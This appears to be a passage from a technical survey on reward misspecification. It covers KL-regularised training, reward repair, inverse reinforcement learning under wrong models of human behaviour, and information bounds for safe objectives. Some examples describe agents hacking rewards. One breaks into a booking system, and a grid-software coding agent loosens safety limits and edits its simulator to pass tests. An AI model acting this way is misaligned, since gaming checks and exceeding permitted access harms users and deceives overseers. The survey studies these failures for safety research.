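For errors in the set, the last term is at most zero, so overrating can raise the new policy's score by at most $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$. The error $\Delta=\frac1\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is in the set and reaches this limit. Training with a KL penalty therefore finds the policy with the best worst case over the set.

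The set allows large errors only if they are exponentially rare under the reference policy. It also requires the proxy to underrate some options if it overrates others. This second requirement matters less than it seems, because adding a constant to the proxy leaves the trained policy unchanged. For an error outside the set, the guarantee drops by

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta}].$$

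The reference model in the earlier example gives a bad answer, worth −1, once in 1,000 times, but the proxy scores that answer as 1. At $\beta=2$, the trained model's average true reward is guaranteed to be at least −0.023. At $\beta=10$, the guarantee is only −0.996, barely above the worst possible result. The second guarantee is poor because the trained model does give bad answers 96% of the time.

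Many real errors are outside the set or substantially weaken the guarantee. A proxy based on human approval may greatly overrate an answer that deceives the people judging it. Heavy-tailed errors are outside the set at every $\beta$, because the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is infinite. Moderate errors also matter if they are common. If half of the reference model's answers are flattering and the proxy overrates those by 1, the guarantee at $\beta=2$ drops by about 0.72. The set covers only errors in the reward, so a wrong model of the environment needs a separate argument.

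On the same view, each guarantee in this section starts from an assumption about overrating under the reference policy and limits how much harm that overrating can do under a new policy.

| Assumption about $\Delta$ under the reference policy | Most it can cost the new policy |
|---|---|
| Never negative, with average at most $k$ | $k$ times the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities |
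| Average 0 and variance at most $v$ | $\sqrt{v\,\chi^2}$ |
| Average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ at most 1 | $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$ |

A quantilizer keeps the largest ratio at or below $1/q$, so it can tolerate rare errors of any size as long as the average error is small. A KL penalty lets the policy move much further towards rare behaviour, but its guarantee requires that large errors hardly ever occur there. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which errors to guard against. Designers can estimate the average error from a modest sample, but the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ may depend almost entirely on errors too rare to appear in that sample.

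### Learning under a penalty

An agent can also learn the reward while it acts under a KL penalty. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* gives a bound for this case. If the best reward function that the agent can represent is wrong by at most $\zeta$ everywhere, total regret over $T$ single choices grows at most in proportion to

$$\beta\left(d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}+T\zeta^2\right).$$

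Here $N$ is the number of reward functions in the class, $d$ measures how hard they are to tell apart, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because of the second term, the agent may keep losing an amount proportional to $\beta\zeta^2$ at every choice, however long it learns. This loss is small when the error is small, since it scales with the error's square. With the reward already learned, the coverage theorem's formula limits the loss to $\beta\zeta^2/2$, which is 0.01 for $\zeta=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, while the uniform-error bound allows an unpenalised optimiser to lose 0.2.

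However, the two figures measure different things. The smaller one compares the agent with the best policy under the same penalty, and that policy may be mediocre if the reference policy is poor. The algorithm also has to be given $\zeta$ or try several values of it. For tasks with $H$ steps, the misspecification term grows with the cube of $H$, so going from one step to ten can multiply it by 1,000.

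*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead varies the amount of caution by situation. The method reduces the reward where several copies of the agent's value estimate disagree, or where human ratings vary. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, with three simulated annotators in place of people. Its main theorem shows that training settles on a single solution, but doesn't show that this solution is good by the true reward. To get a good solution, the method assumes that the proxy is wrong mainly where the value estimates or ratings visibly disagree. This assumption would fail if a tampered sensor fooled every annotator.

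### Repairing the proxy

All these methods leave the proxy's errors in place and restrict the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the reference policy to find the errors and correct them. It presents a method that starts with a hand-written proxy and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and ask people which of two runs they prefer.
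3. Fit a correction $g(s,a,s')$ that depends on the state, the action and the next state, so that the original proxy plus $g$ agrees with people's choices.
4. Use the corrected proxy in the next round.

The choices alone don't determine the correction. In the boat race, for instance, the correction could match people's preference for a finished race over endless circling by either raising the reward for racing or lowering the reward for circling. The method tends to lower the reward for circling, because it keeps the correction close to zero on the preferred run. If the original proxy already ranked the two runs correctly, it keeps the correction close to zero on both. This assumes that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high somewhere. In case that assumption is wrong, the method gradually weakens its preference for lowering rewards in later rounds.

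On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer preference comparisons. A simulated model of human choice generated these comparisons using the true reward. A variant with extra exploration also has a regret bound, but it only matches earlier bounds for learning from preferences. The bound requires a small environment and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

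Here the reference policy doesn't have to be good, because it serves only as a contrast. But before people can correct the faulty proxy, the method has to let an agent exploit it. This is reasonable in a simulator, but if the agent acts in the real world, the method gives no protection during the first round. People also have to notice what is wrong with a run, so errors that deceive them go uncorrected.

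### The cost of going further

Limits on departure from the reference policy are most restrictive when people want an AI system to do something that policy almost never does. Suppose a language model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and people want it to succeed nearly every time. The new policy then has to make successful answers about 10,000 times as likely. For a quantilizer this means $q=0.0001$, and guaranteeing that the probability of harm stays below 1% requires the reference model to cause harm less than once in a million attempts. To be 95% confident of that, people would have to check about 3 million attempts and find no harm.

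Designers can also move in stages, with each new policy serving as the reference policy for the next. Four stages with $q=0.1$ multiply the probability of success by the same 10,000. At each stage, people need to show only that the current policy causes harm in less than 0.1% of attempts, which takes about 3,000 harmless attempts. Without fresh checks, the factors of 10 multiply and staging gains nothing. Even with them, a policy may fail a check partway, and the designers must then stop or repair the proxy before continuing.

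## Rewards inferred with a wrong model of human behaviour

Keeping a policy close to trusted behaviour makes it safer but limits it to roughly what people already do. If a system could work out what people were trying to achieve, it could pursue the same ends in situations they had never faced. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by inferring the reward behind a person's behaviour. The inferred reward is a proxy, and it can be wrong even with unlimited data, because the method has to assume how people's choices depend on what they want.

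### Three models of how people choose

A behavioural model is a function $f$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns the policy $f(R)$ of a person who has that reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three most common models. Under optimality, the person always takes an action of the highest value. Under Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to

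$$e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then acting optimally. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. (With two options and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models to comparisons.) Under maximal causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for choosing at random.

Nobody behaves exactly like this. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite evidence that people are sensitive to risk and don't discount the future at a constant rate. They expect that no behavioural model will ever be completely accurate, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

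*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead, so they head for a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

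### Rewards that rank policies identically

Some differences between rewards make no difference to which policies are better. The best known is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole course of events the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

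Suppose a traveller can go from A to C directly, for a reward of 0, or through B, for a reward of 0 on the first leg and 1 on the second. With $\gamma=0.9$, the route through B is worth 0.9. If $\Phi(B)=1000$ and the other two potentials are 0, the reward becomes 900 on the first leg and −999 on the second, but the route is still worth $900-0.9\times999=0.9$.

A second harmless change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an action has two equally likely results, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. The third change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

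### Wrong models that still give the right reward

Suppose a learner assumes the model $f$, but the person behaves according to $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. They also require that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ can explain every policy $g$ produces, and that learning with $f$ gives a reward equivalent to $R^*$ when the person does behave according to $f$. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards rank all policies identically or only that they have the same optimal policies.

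| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong $\beta$ | Any behaviour that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong $\alpha$ | No simple description |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so the learner gets only the scale of the rewards wrong. If only the optimal policies matter, the Boltzmann model also tolerates almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action in each state is still the most common. It fails for people who usually do the wrong thing, such as someone who wants healthy teeth but puts off the dentist most weeks.

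The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. If it were robust to some other model $g$, the inferred reward would have the same optimal actions as the true one. The optimality model would then predict the same behaviour for both rewards, so $g$ would have to be the optimality model itself.

### A wrong discount factor or a wrong picture of the world

Potential shaping is harmless only at the discount factor it was designed for. At $\gamma=0.91$, the route through B is worth 0.91 under the traveller's original reward but $900-0.91\times999=-9.09$ under the shaped reward, which makes the direct route better. A traveller who discounts at 0.9 behaves identically under both rewards, so no amount of data on that traveller can distinguish them. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem occurs in every environment where actions have any effect on what comes next. If a behavioural model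 is unaffected by potential shaping, as nearly all natural ones are, a wrong discount factor removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies.

Wrong dynamics, meaning wrong probabilities for what each action leads to, have the same effect through the second harmless change. Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example on a grid in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Suppose a person believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right goes straight or to either diagonal with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, which also averages 1. Under both rewards, each leftward movement earns the negative of its rightward counterpart, and vertical movement earns 0. The person behaves identically under the two rewards,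 but on a floor with good grip, going right is better under the first and going left is better under the second.

A wrongly inferred reward may cause no visible errors in the environment where the system learned it. If the system assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong discount factor and then plans with the same wrong factor in the same environment, the two errors cancel, and it does whatever the person most often did. If the person misunderstands the environment, the system copies their mistakes too. The danger is greater when somebody later corrects the assumption or uses the reward in another environment. Such reuse is a main reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour. Even when the model is correct, none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies under new dynamics.

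### STARC distances

Skalse and Abate (2023) supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly the right ranking of policies. To check this, they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. Comparing reward values directly is misleading. The traveller's two rewards differ by up to 1,000 but are equivalent at $\gamma=0.9$, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same act are close together but favour opposite behaviour.

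The later paper uses a STARC distance, which takes three steps to compute:

1. From all the versions of a reward that potential shaping and redistribution can produce, take the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two results, the distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$, so it is closely related to the angle that Karwowski and colleagues use for their stopping rule. An angle of 10° gives about 0.09 and an angle of 60° gives 0.5. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly a right angle, but by their definition a right angle gives about 0.71.)

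The distance also limits regret. Suppose a system switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The true value lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible values, is at most a constant times the distance. A matching lower bound shows that when the distance is large, some switch of this kind causes a large loss.

### The theorem on ε-robustness

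Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ under consideration:

1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

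The first condition is the guarantee itself, that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The second requires the same when the model is correct, which excludes cases where two errors happen to cancel. The third ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out, and the fourth requires only that the model is misspecified.

Now suppose that $f$ gives two rewards the same policy only if their distance is zero, as the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models do. The theorem is that $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ exactly when $g$ differs from $f$ and

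$$g(R)=f(t(R))$$

for some function $t$ that moves every reward by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$.

To prove one direction, suppose that $g$ has this form. The learner sees $f(t(R^*))$ and infers a reward at distance zero from $t(R^*)$, and $t(R^*)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$. For the other direction, by the third condition, for each $R$ there is a reward $t(R)$ with $f(t(R))=g(R)$, and by the first condition $t(R)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $R$.

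Inferring rewards with a model is robust to a person's deviations from it only if the person acts exactly like somebody who fits the model perfectly and wants something slightly different. How unusual the behaviour looks is a poor guide to whether a deviation matters. A large change in $\beta$ is harmless even though it alters behaviour a great deal, while a tiny error in the discount factor can be serious.

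The 2024 paper proves that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics can matter. If a model's predictions don't change under the corresponding harmless change to the reward, then any such error means the model is not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. In the traveller example, at a discount factor of 0.91, the route through B is worth −9.09 with $\Phi(B)=1000$ and 10.91 with $\Phi(B)=-1000$. As the potentials grow, the distance between two such rewards approaches 1. The traveller behaves the same way under both, so the learner infers the same reward from each, and that reward can't be much closer than 0.5 to both of them.

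These counterexamples need extreme rewards. In the traveller's case, the ranking reverses only if $\Phi(B)$ exceeds 91. The traveller would then receive a reward of more than 80 for the first leg and lose nearly all of it afterwards, in a choice where about 1 is at stake. If the mismatch is only 0.001, $\Phi(B)$ has to exceed 901. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such rewards could restore a guarantee, provided the true reward isn't one of them.

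They also prove that a continuous behavioural model is not robust to arbitrary small changes in behaviour. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 0.01. The person picks the better option 50.25% of the time, and would pick that same option 49.75% of the time if the preference were reversed. Telling the two preferences apart takes more than 100,000 observed choices, although the two reward functions are at distance 1. Choosing the worse option by mistake loses only 0.01 in reward.

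Requiring the whole reward to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because a large shaping term can meet that minimum while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny. It would help to know the size of the reward that remains after the first step of the STARC calculation. Among remaining rewards of the same known size, the Boltzmann model is continuous and never gives two rewards the same policy. With finitely many states and actions, a small enough change in behaviour then implies a small change in the inferred reward.

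### When the reward error stays proportionate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they begin with a counterexample. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, and the learner picks the parameters under which its model of human behaviour makes the observed actions most probable. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any environment with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

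In their example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether low or high actions earn more. The data consist of one action, exactly 1, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a $\theta$ near 1. But the person's $\theta$ is near 0, and people with such a $\theta$ are a billion times more likely to act within a minute interval around 1 than the model predicts. If the interval has a width of $10^{-12}$, the person acts within it about 3 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence from the model is only about 0.006 nats. The observed action is the person's single most likely one, but it is very unrepresentative of what the person does.

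For their positive result, Hong and colleagues average over the data that the person would really produce. They also assume that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some $c>0$. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, they prove that the average squared error satisfies

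$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where KL is the divergence of the person's behaviour from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. The learner picks the $\theta$ with the highest score, where the score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions. Because the score curves downwards, $\theta^*$ scores at least $\frac c2\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ less than the learner's choice, $\tilde\theta$. A perfect prediction of the person would score higher than the model at $\theta^*$ by exactly the KL divergence, and no $\theta$ can score higher than a perfect prediction, so $\frac c2\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ is at most the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues assume that both the person and the model are log-concave, but this argument needs this only of the model, which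 designers choose and can check.

Suppose a person chooses between two options whose rewards differ by $\theta^*=1$. The Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ predicts that they will pick the better option 73% of the time, but they pick it 70% of the time. The learner therefore infers a difference of 0.85, an error of 0.15. If designers know that $\theta$ lies between −2 and 2, then $c$ is about 0.105 and the bound on the error is 0.21. If they know only that $\theta$ lies between −6 and 6, the bound is 1.4. The guarantee is weaker for people with strong preferences, because someone who nearly always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly they prefer it.

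Log-concavity can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a task on a grid of nine cells where going up is best if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The score can then have two peaks, and a small error in the model may make the learner pick the wrong one.

The key difference between the two papers is the assumption that each reward under consideration produces distinct behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single best reward, and strong log-concavity of the model implies that no two rewards lead to the same policy. If two did, every action would have the same probability under both, and strong log-concavity would make every action more probable under the reward halfway between them. This is impossible because probabilities add up to one. A class of rewards that satisfies the assumption therefore can't contain two rewards that differ only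 by potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate use such pairs to construct their counterexamples.

Skalse and Abate object that uniqueness fails in most real cases and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring error in the reward parameters, since a small error there can reverse the ranking of policies. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because they don't know in which environment the reward will be used, and some environments would magnify any disagreement.

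The experiments by Hong and colleagues fit their theorem. In small grid worlds, a simulated person underestimated how often moves go astray or cared too little about later rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence. They also had 10 people play the game Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The closer the model was to a policy that imitated these players, the more accurate the inferred location of the landing pad they were aiming for. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, so the inferred reward could not differ from the true one by potential shaping.

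Their theory also includes a bound for a wrong discount factor. The bound is proportional to the mismatch but far too loose to explain the experiments. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of about 167 nats.

### Preferences and irrationality

If no standard model is accurate, a learner could try to infer the behavioural model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns rewards into policies. Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

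Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, and they point to three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts out a fixed policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

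Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's policy, and these three add almost nothing beyond that. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments.

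Another part of their argument doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing both the correct planner and the correct reward produces a pair that predicts the same behaviour in every situation, and its program is only slightly longer. For example, a person who likes coffee and is good at getting it becomes a person who hates coffee and is equally bad at avoiding it. This assumes a programming language in which reversing something is easy, as it is in any ordinary language.

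A system that can't rule out the reversed reward can't guarantee low regret. For any policy, the regret under $R$ and the regret under $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst values under $R$, so one of them is at least half that gap.

The learner in this argument already knows the person's whole policy, so more observation wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reversed pair, but not the explanation that nobody ever makes a mistake. People often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, but nobody has yet written down a minimal set.

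### What this means for learning from human feedback

Anca Dragan co-authored both *Human irrationality* and the paper by Hong and colleagues. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) applies their results to training on human feedback, which typically relies on the noisily rational model. Dragan calls that model "completely wrong" but sometimes useful, and says that log-concavity is probably not quite true of people. Dragan concludes that better models of people will probably give better rewards, and that large AI models might help to build them. The theorem supports the claim that better models give better rewards if the parameters describe rewards that behaviour can distinguish, but not for an unrestricted class of rewards.

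Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gave examples of misleading feedback. In one, a user asks an AI agent to book a table at a full restaurant. The agent breaks into the booking system and gives the user somebody else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and approves. A learner that assumes the user knew what happened will infer that the user approves of the break-in. Someone with an addiction may also approve of replies that feed it, despite wanting to quit.

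The restaurant case resembles the wrong dynamics in Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the user is mistaken about what the agent's actions did. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised controlled experiment on such mistakes. It reports that people's feedback reflects their misconceptions about how an environment works, so standard methods can treat a false belief as a preference.

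Dragan no longer expects capable models to lack information about what people want. A current model can correctly answer that "clean up the room" doesn't include knocking down a carefully built house of cards. The difficulty is turning this information into a training objective. In one of Dragan's examples, a model that had to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it accepted the plan when asked only for yes or no.

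Dragan also recommends that systems keep track of many possible rewards instead of only the best fit. This helps when the data are consistent with several rewards, for instance when people have liked answers with a few emojis but nobody has tested answers full of them. It doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased, as in the restaurant example.

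## How much information a safe objective must contain

Biased feedback is one obstacle to learning what people want. Another may be that people would have to give far too much feedback, even if all of it were accurate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe to optimise. Cross and colleagues had proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. The new bound covers every proxy that contains too little information, though only on average over the possible true rewards and environments.

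### Two baselines and a threshold

In this model, reward depends only on the final outcome, and true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designers choose the proxy first. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

One baseline, the contemporary value, is the highest average true value of any policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. The other, the primordial value, is the highest average true value that an agent can get if it knows the environment perfectly but optimises a reward function chosen with no information.

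Marklund and colleagues expect the contemporary value to be much higher. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would be dangerous because it is competent. It would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one.

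They call a result catastrophic if average true value falls below a threshold, which can lie almost anywhere between the two baselines. This definition can include some fairly mild results. If the threshold is set at the contemporary value, any average result worse than an uninformed policy's counts as catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does today, and if it acts at random, it will struggle to get any change accepted. But if it maximises a proxy that penalises outages and rewards passing simulation tests, it may do harm. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so in the example the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could patch this flaw once they knew of it, but the researchers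 argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

### The bound

The mutual information $I(R;\hat R)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy $\hat R$ reduces uncertainty about the true reward $R$. If the agent builds the proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designers, the message needs at least this many bits. Allowing the length to vary could save only a little, at most about 33 bits on average for a bound of 2.3 billion bits.

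The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about. Let $p$ be the greatest attainability of any outcome, after averaging over environments. Let $v$ be the threshold, and let $b$ be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. If the average true value is at least $v$, then

$$I(R;\hat R)\;\ge\;\frac1p\left(v\log_2\frac vb+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right).$$

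The bracket is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability $v$ and one that does so with probability $b$. It measures roughly how much information it takes to find a safe outcome. If one outcome in 100 is safe ($b=0.01$), naming one that is certain to be safe ($v=1$) takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Naming one that is safe half the time ($v=0.5$) takes about 2.3 bits.

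The factor $1/p$ multiplies this amount of information because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Specifying a single safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to include many alternatives. If no outcome has an average probability above one in a billion of being attainable, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 291 megabytes.

### Why the bits add up

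Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a special case. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. A small share of outcomes, say 1%, is safe, and each outcome is attainable with probability $1/L$, independently of everything else. A much larger share of policies is safe, so a random policy does far better than a random outcome.

The proof generates the attainable outcomes in an equivalent way:

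1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to $L$.
2. Draw one label at random, and make exactly the outcomes with that label attainable.

The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. The designers fixed the proxy before the draw, so it determines $L$ choices, one for each label. For average true value to reach $v$, these choices must be safe with average probability $v$.

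Without information, each choice would be safe with probability 0.01. Raising this to a higher probability requires at least as much information as the KL divergence between coins with those two probabilities. Outcomes with different labels have independent rewards, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the required amounts add up. Because KL divergence is convex, reaching an average probability of $v$ takes the least information when every choice is equally reliable. The total is therefore at least $L$ times the information needed for one choice. With 1,000 labels and a threshold of 0.5, this is about 2,300 bits.

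The general proof uses a ranking of outcomes by their estimated true reward, given the proxy, instead of the labels. The agent can reach each outcome with an average probability of at most $p$, so its average true value can't exceed the average true reward of roughly the top $1/p$ outcomes. All of these have to be good on average, and making each of them good requires information. $b$ includes half a standard deviation because the proof replaces negative rewards with zero, which can raise the average reward by up to that much. If no reward is negative, $b$ can be the primordial value alone.

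### What would make the bound prohibitive

The table gives the bound for a threshold of 0.5.

| Baseline $b$ | $p$ = one in a thousand | $p$ = one in a billion | $p$ = one in $10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 291 bytes | 291 megabytes | 291 terabytes |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.1 kilobytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 1,100 terabytes |
| $10^{-100}$ | 21 kilobytes | 21 gigabytes | 21,000 terabytes |

Attainability matters far more than the baseline, which has little effect because the bound grows only with its logarithm. Whether a given number of bits is prohibitive also depends on how people supply them. A 291-megabyte file is small, but a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 billion choices to supply that much information, nearly 8,000 times the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues.

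Marklund and colleagues argue that the coding agent's objective must contain far more information. For this agent, an outcome is a whole record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. The contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes, and they conclude that specifying "millions or billions of terabytes" is prohibitive.

Describing an outcome in full takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to point to a safe one in a list, even if every item on the list is a terabyte long. For the bracket in the bound to reach half a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, $b$ would have to be about $2^{-8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Such a small value is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible terabyte of data, since nearly all of them would be gibberish. But a short rule can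 exclude all the gibberish if the agent can generalise from one outcome to another.

The attainability of any single record is tiny. If records include 1,000 fair coin tosses that the agent can't influence, no record has a probability above $2^{-1000}$, and the bound exceeds $10^{300}$ bits. But the bound is this large only because the theorem treats the rewards of different records as unrelated, even when the records differ only in one coin toss that nobody cares about.

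A second theorem therefore assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The same formula holds, except that $p$ is now the agent's highest achievable average probability of reaching any one group. If the agent can reliably reach even one group in every environment, $p$ is 1 and the bound for $b=0.01$ falls to 2.3 bits.

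Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping makes little difference. They assume the environment is deterministic and that outcomes in the same group are attainable in exactly the same environments, so a group is no easier to reach than any of its members. The second assumption is hard to accept for a group of similar software logs. Suppose a group contains 10 billion logs, each attainable in one environment in a billion, independently of the others. The agent can reach at least one of them in more than 99.99% of environments. A group such as "the grid keeps running and its operators stay in control" might be attainable in almost every environment.

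The coding-agent example therefore doesn't establish a prohibitive lower bound, because the bound depends mostly on how attainable the most attainable group is, and the example doesn't estimate that. But a small lower bound isn't evidence that a safe objective is easy to specify, since the information actually needed could be much greater.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

| Assumption | How far Marklund and colleagues relax it |
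|---|---|
| Different outcomes have independent rewards | Partly, by allowing groups with a shared reward |
| Knowing what is attainable gives no information about what is good | Not relaxed |
| The objective never changes | Not relaxed, though they recommend updating it |
| Only outcomes earn reward | Not relaxed |
| Designers choose the proxy without knowing the environment | Not relaxed |
| The agent optimises perfectly | Relaxed in a separate theorem on limited optimisation |

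A bound in the billions of bits depends mainly on the independence assumption. A proxy can't contain more information about the true reward than the true reward does. If a one-megabyte program could describe everything people want, 8 million bits would be enough to specify it exactly. The bound can therefore be in the billions only if human preferences can't be compressed that far, which independent rewards guarantee when there are enough groups. But real preferences have a lot of structure. For example, someone who learns that people dislike blackouts in one city can infer that they dislike them in the next. Nobody knows how many bits would remain after using all such structure.

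The whole factor of $1/p$ comes from the designers' ignorance of the environment. In the special case with a billion labels, if they could narrow the possibilities to 1,000 before choosing the proxy, the bound would fall from 2.3 billion bits to 2,300. Designers of a coding agent know a lot about the company that will use it, but they know less about what a far more capable system could make happen.

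Fixing the objective in advance has a similar effect, because people have to account for outcomes that never become possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead get feedback as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and infer preferences from its environment. They leave open when these methods would prevent catastrophe.

Rewarding only outcomes excludes objectives that judge the agent's actions directly, such as imitating what people do. This matters because "do nothing" is a very short instruction that keeps the contemporary value, but designers can't express it as a reward for outcomes unless they know what outcome it leads to. Marklund and colleagues focus on rewards for outcomes because designers can use them to ask for something they don't know how to do, such as curing cancer.

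They write in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This is too strong, given how many assumptions they don't relax. They also acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which isn't explicitly optimising an objective. They leave to future work whether such a system behaves as if it were.

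### The Goldilocks theorem

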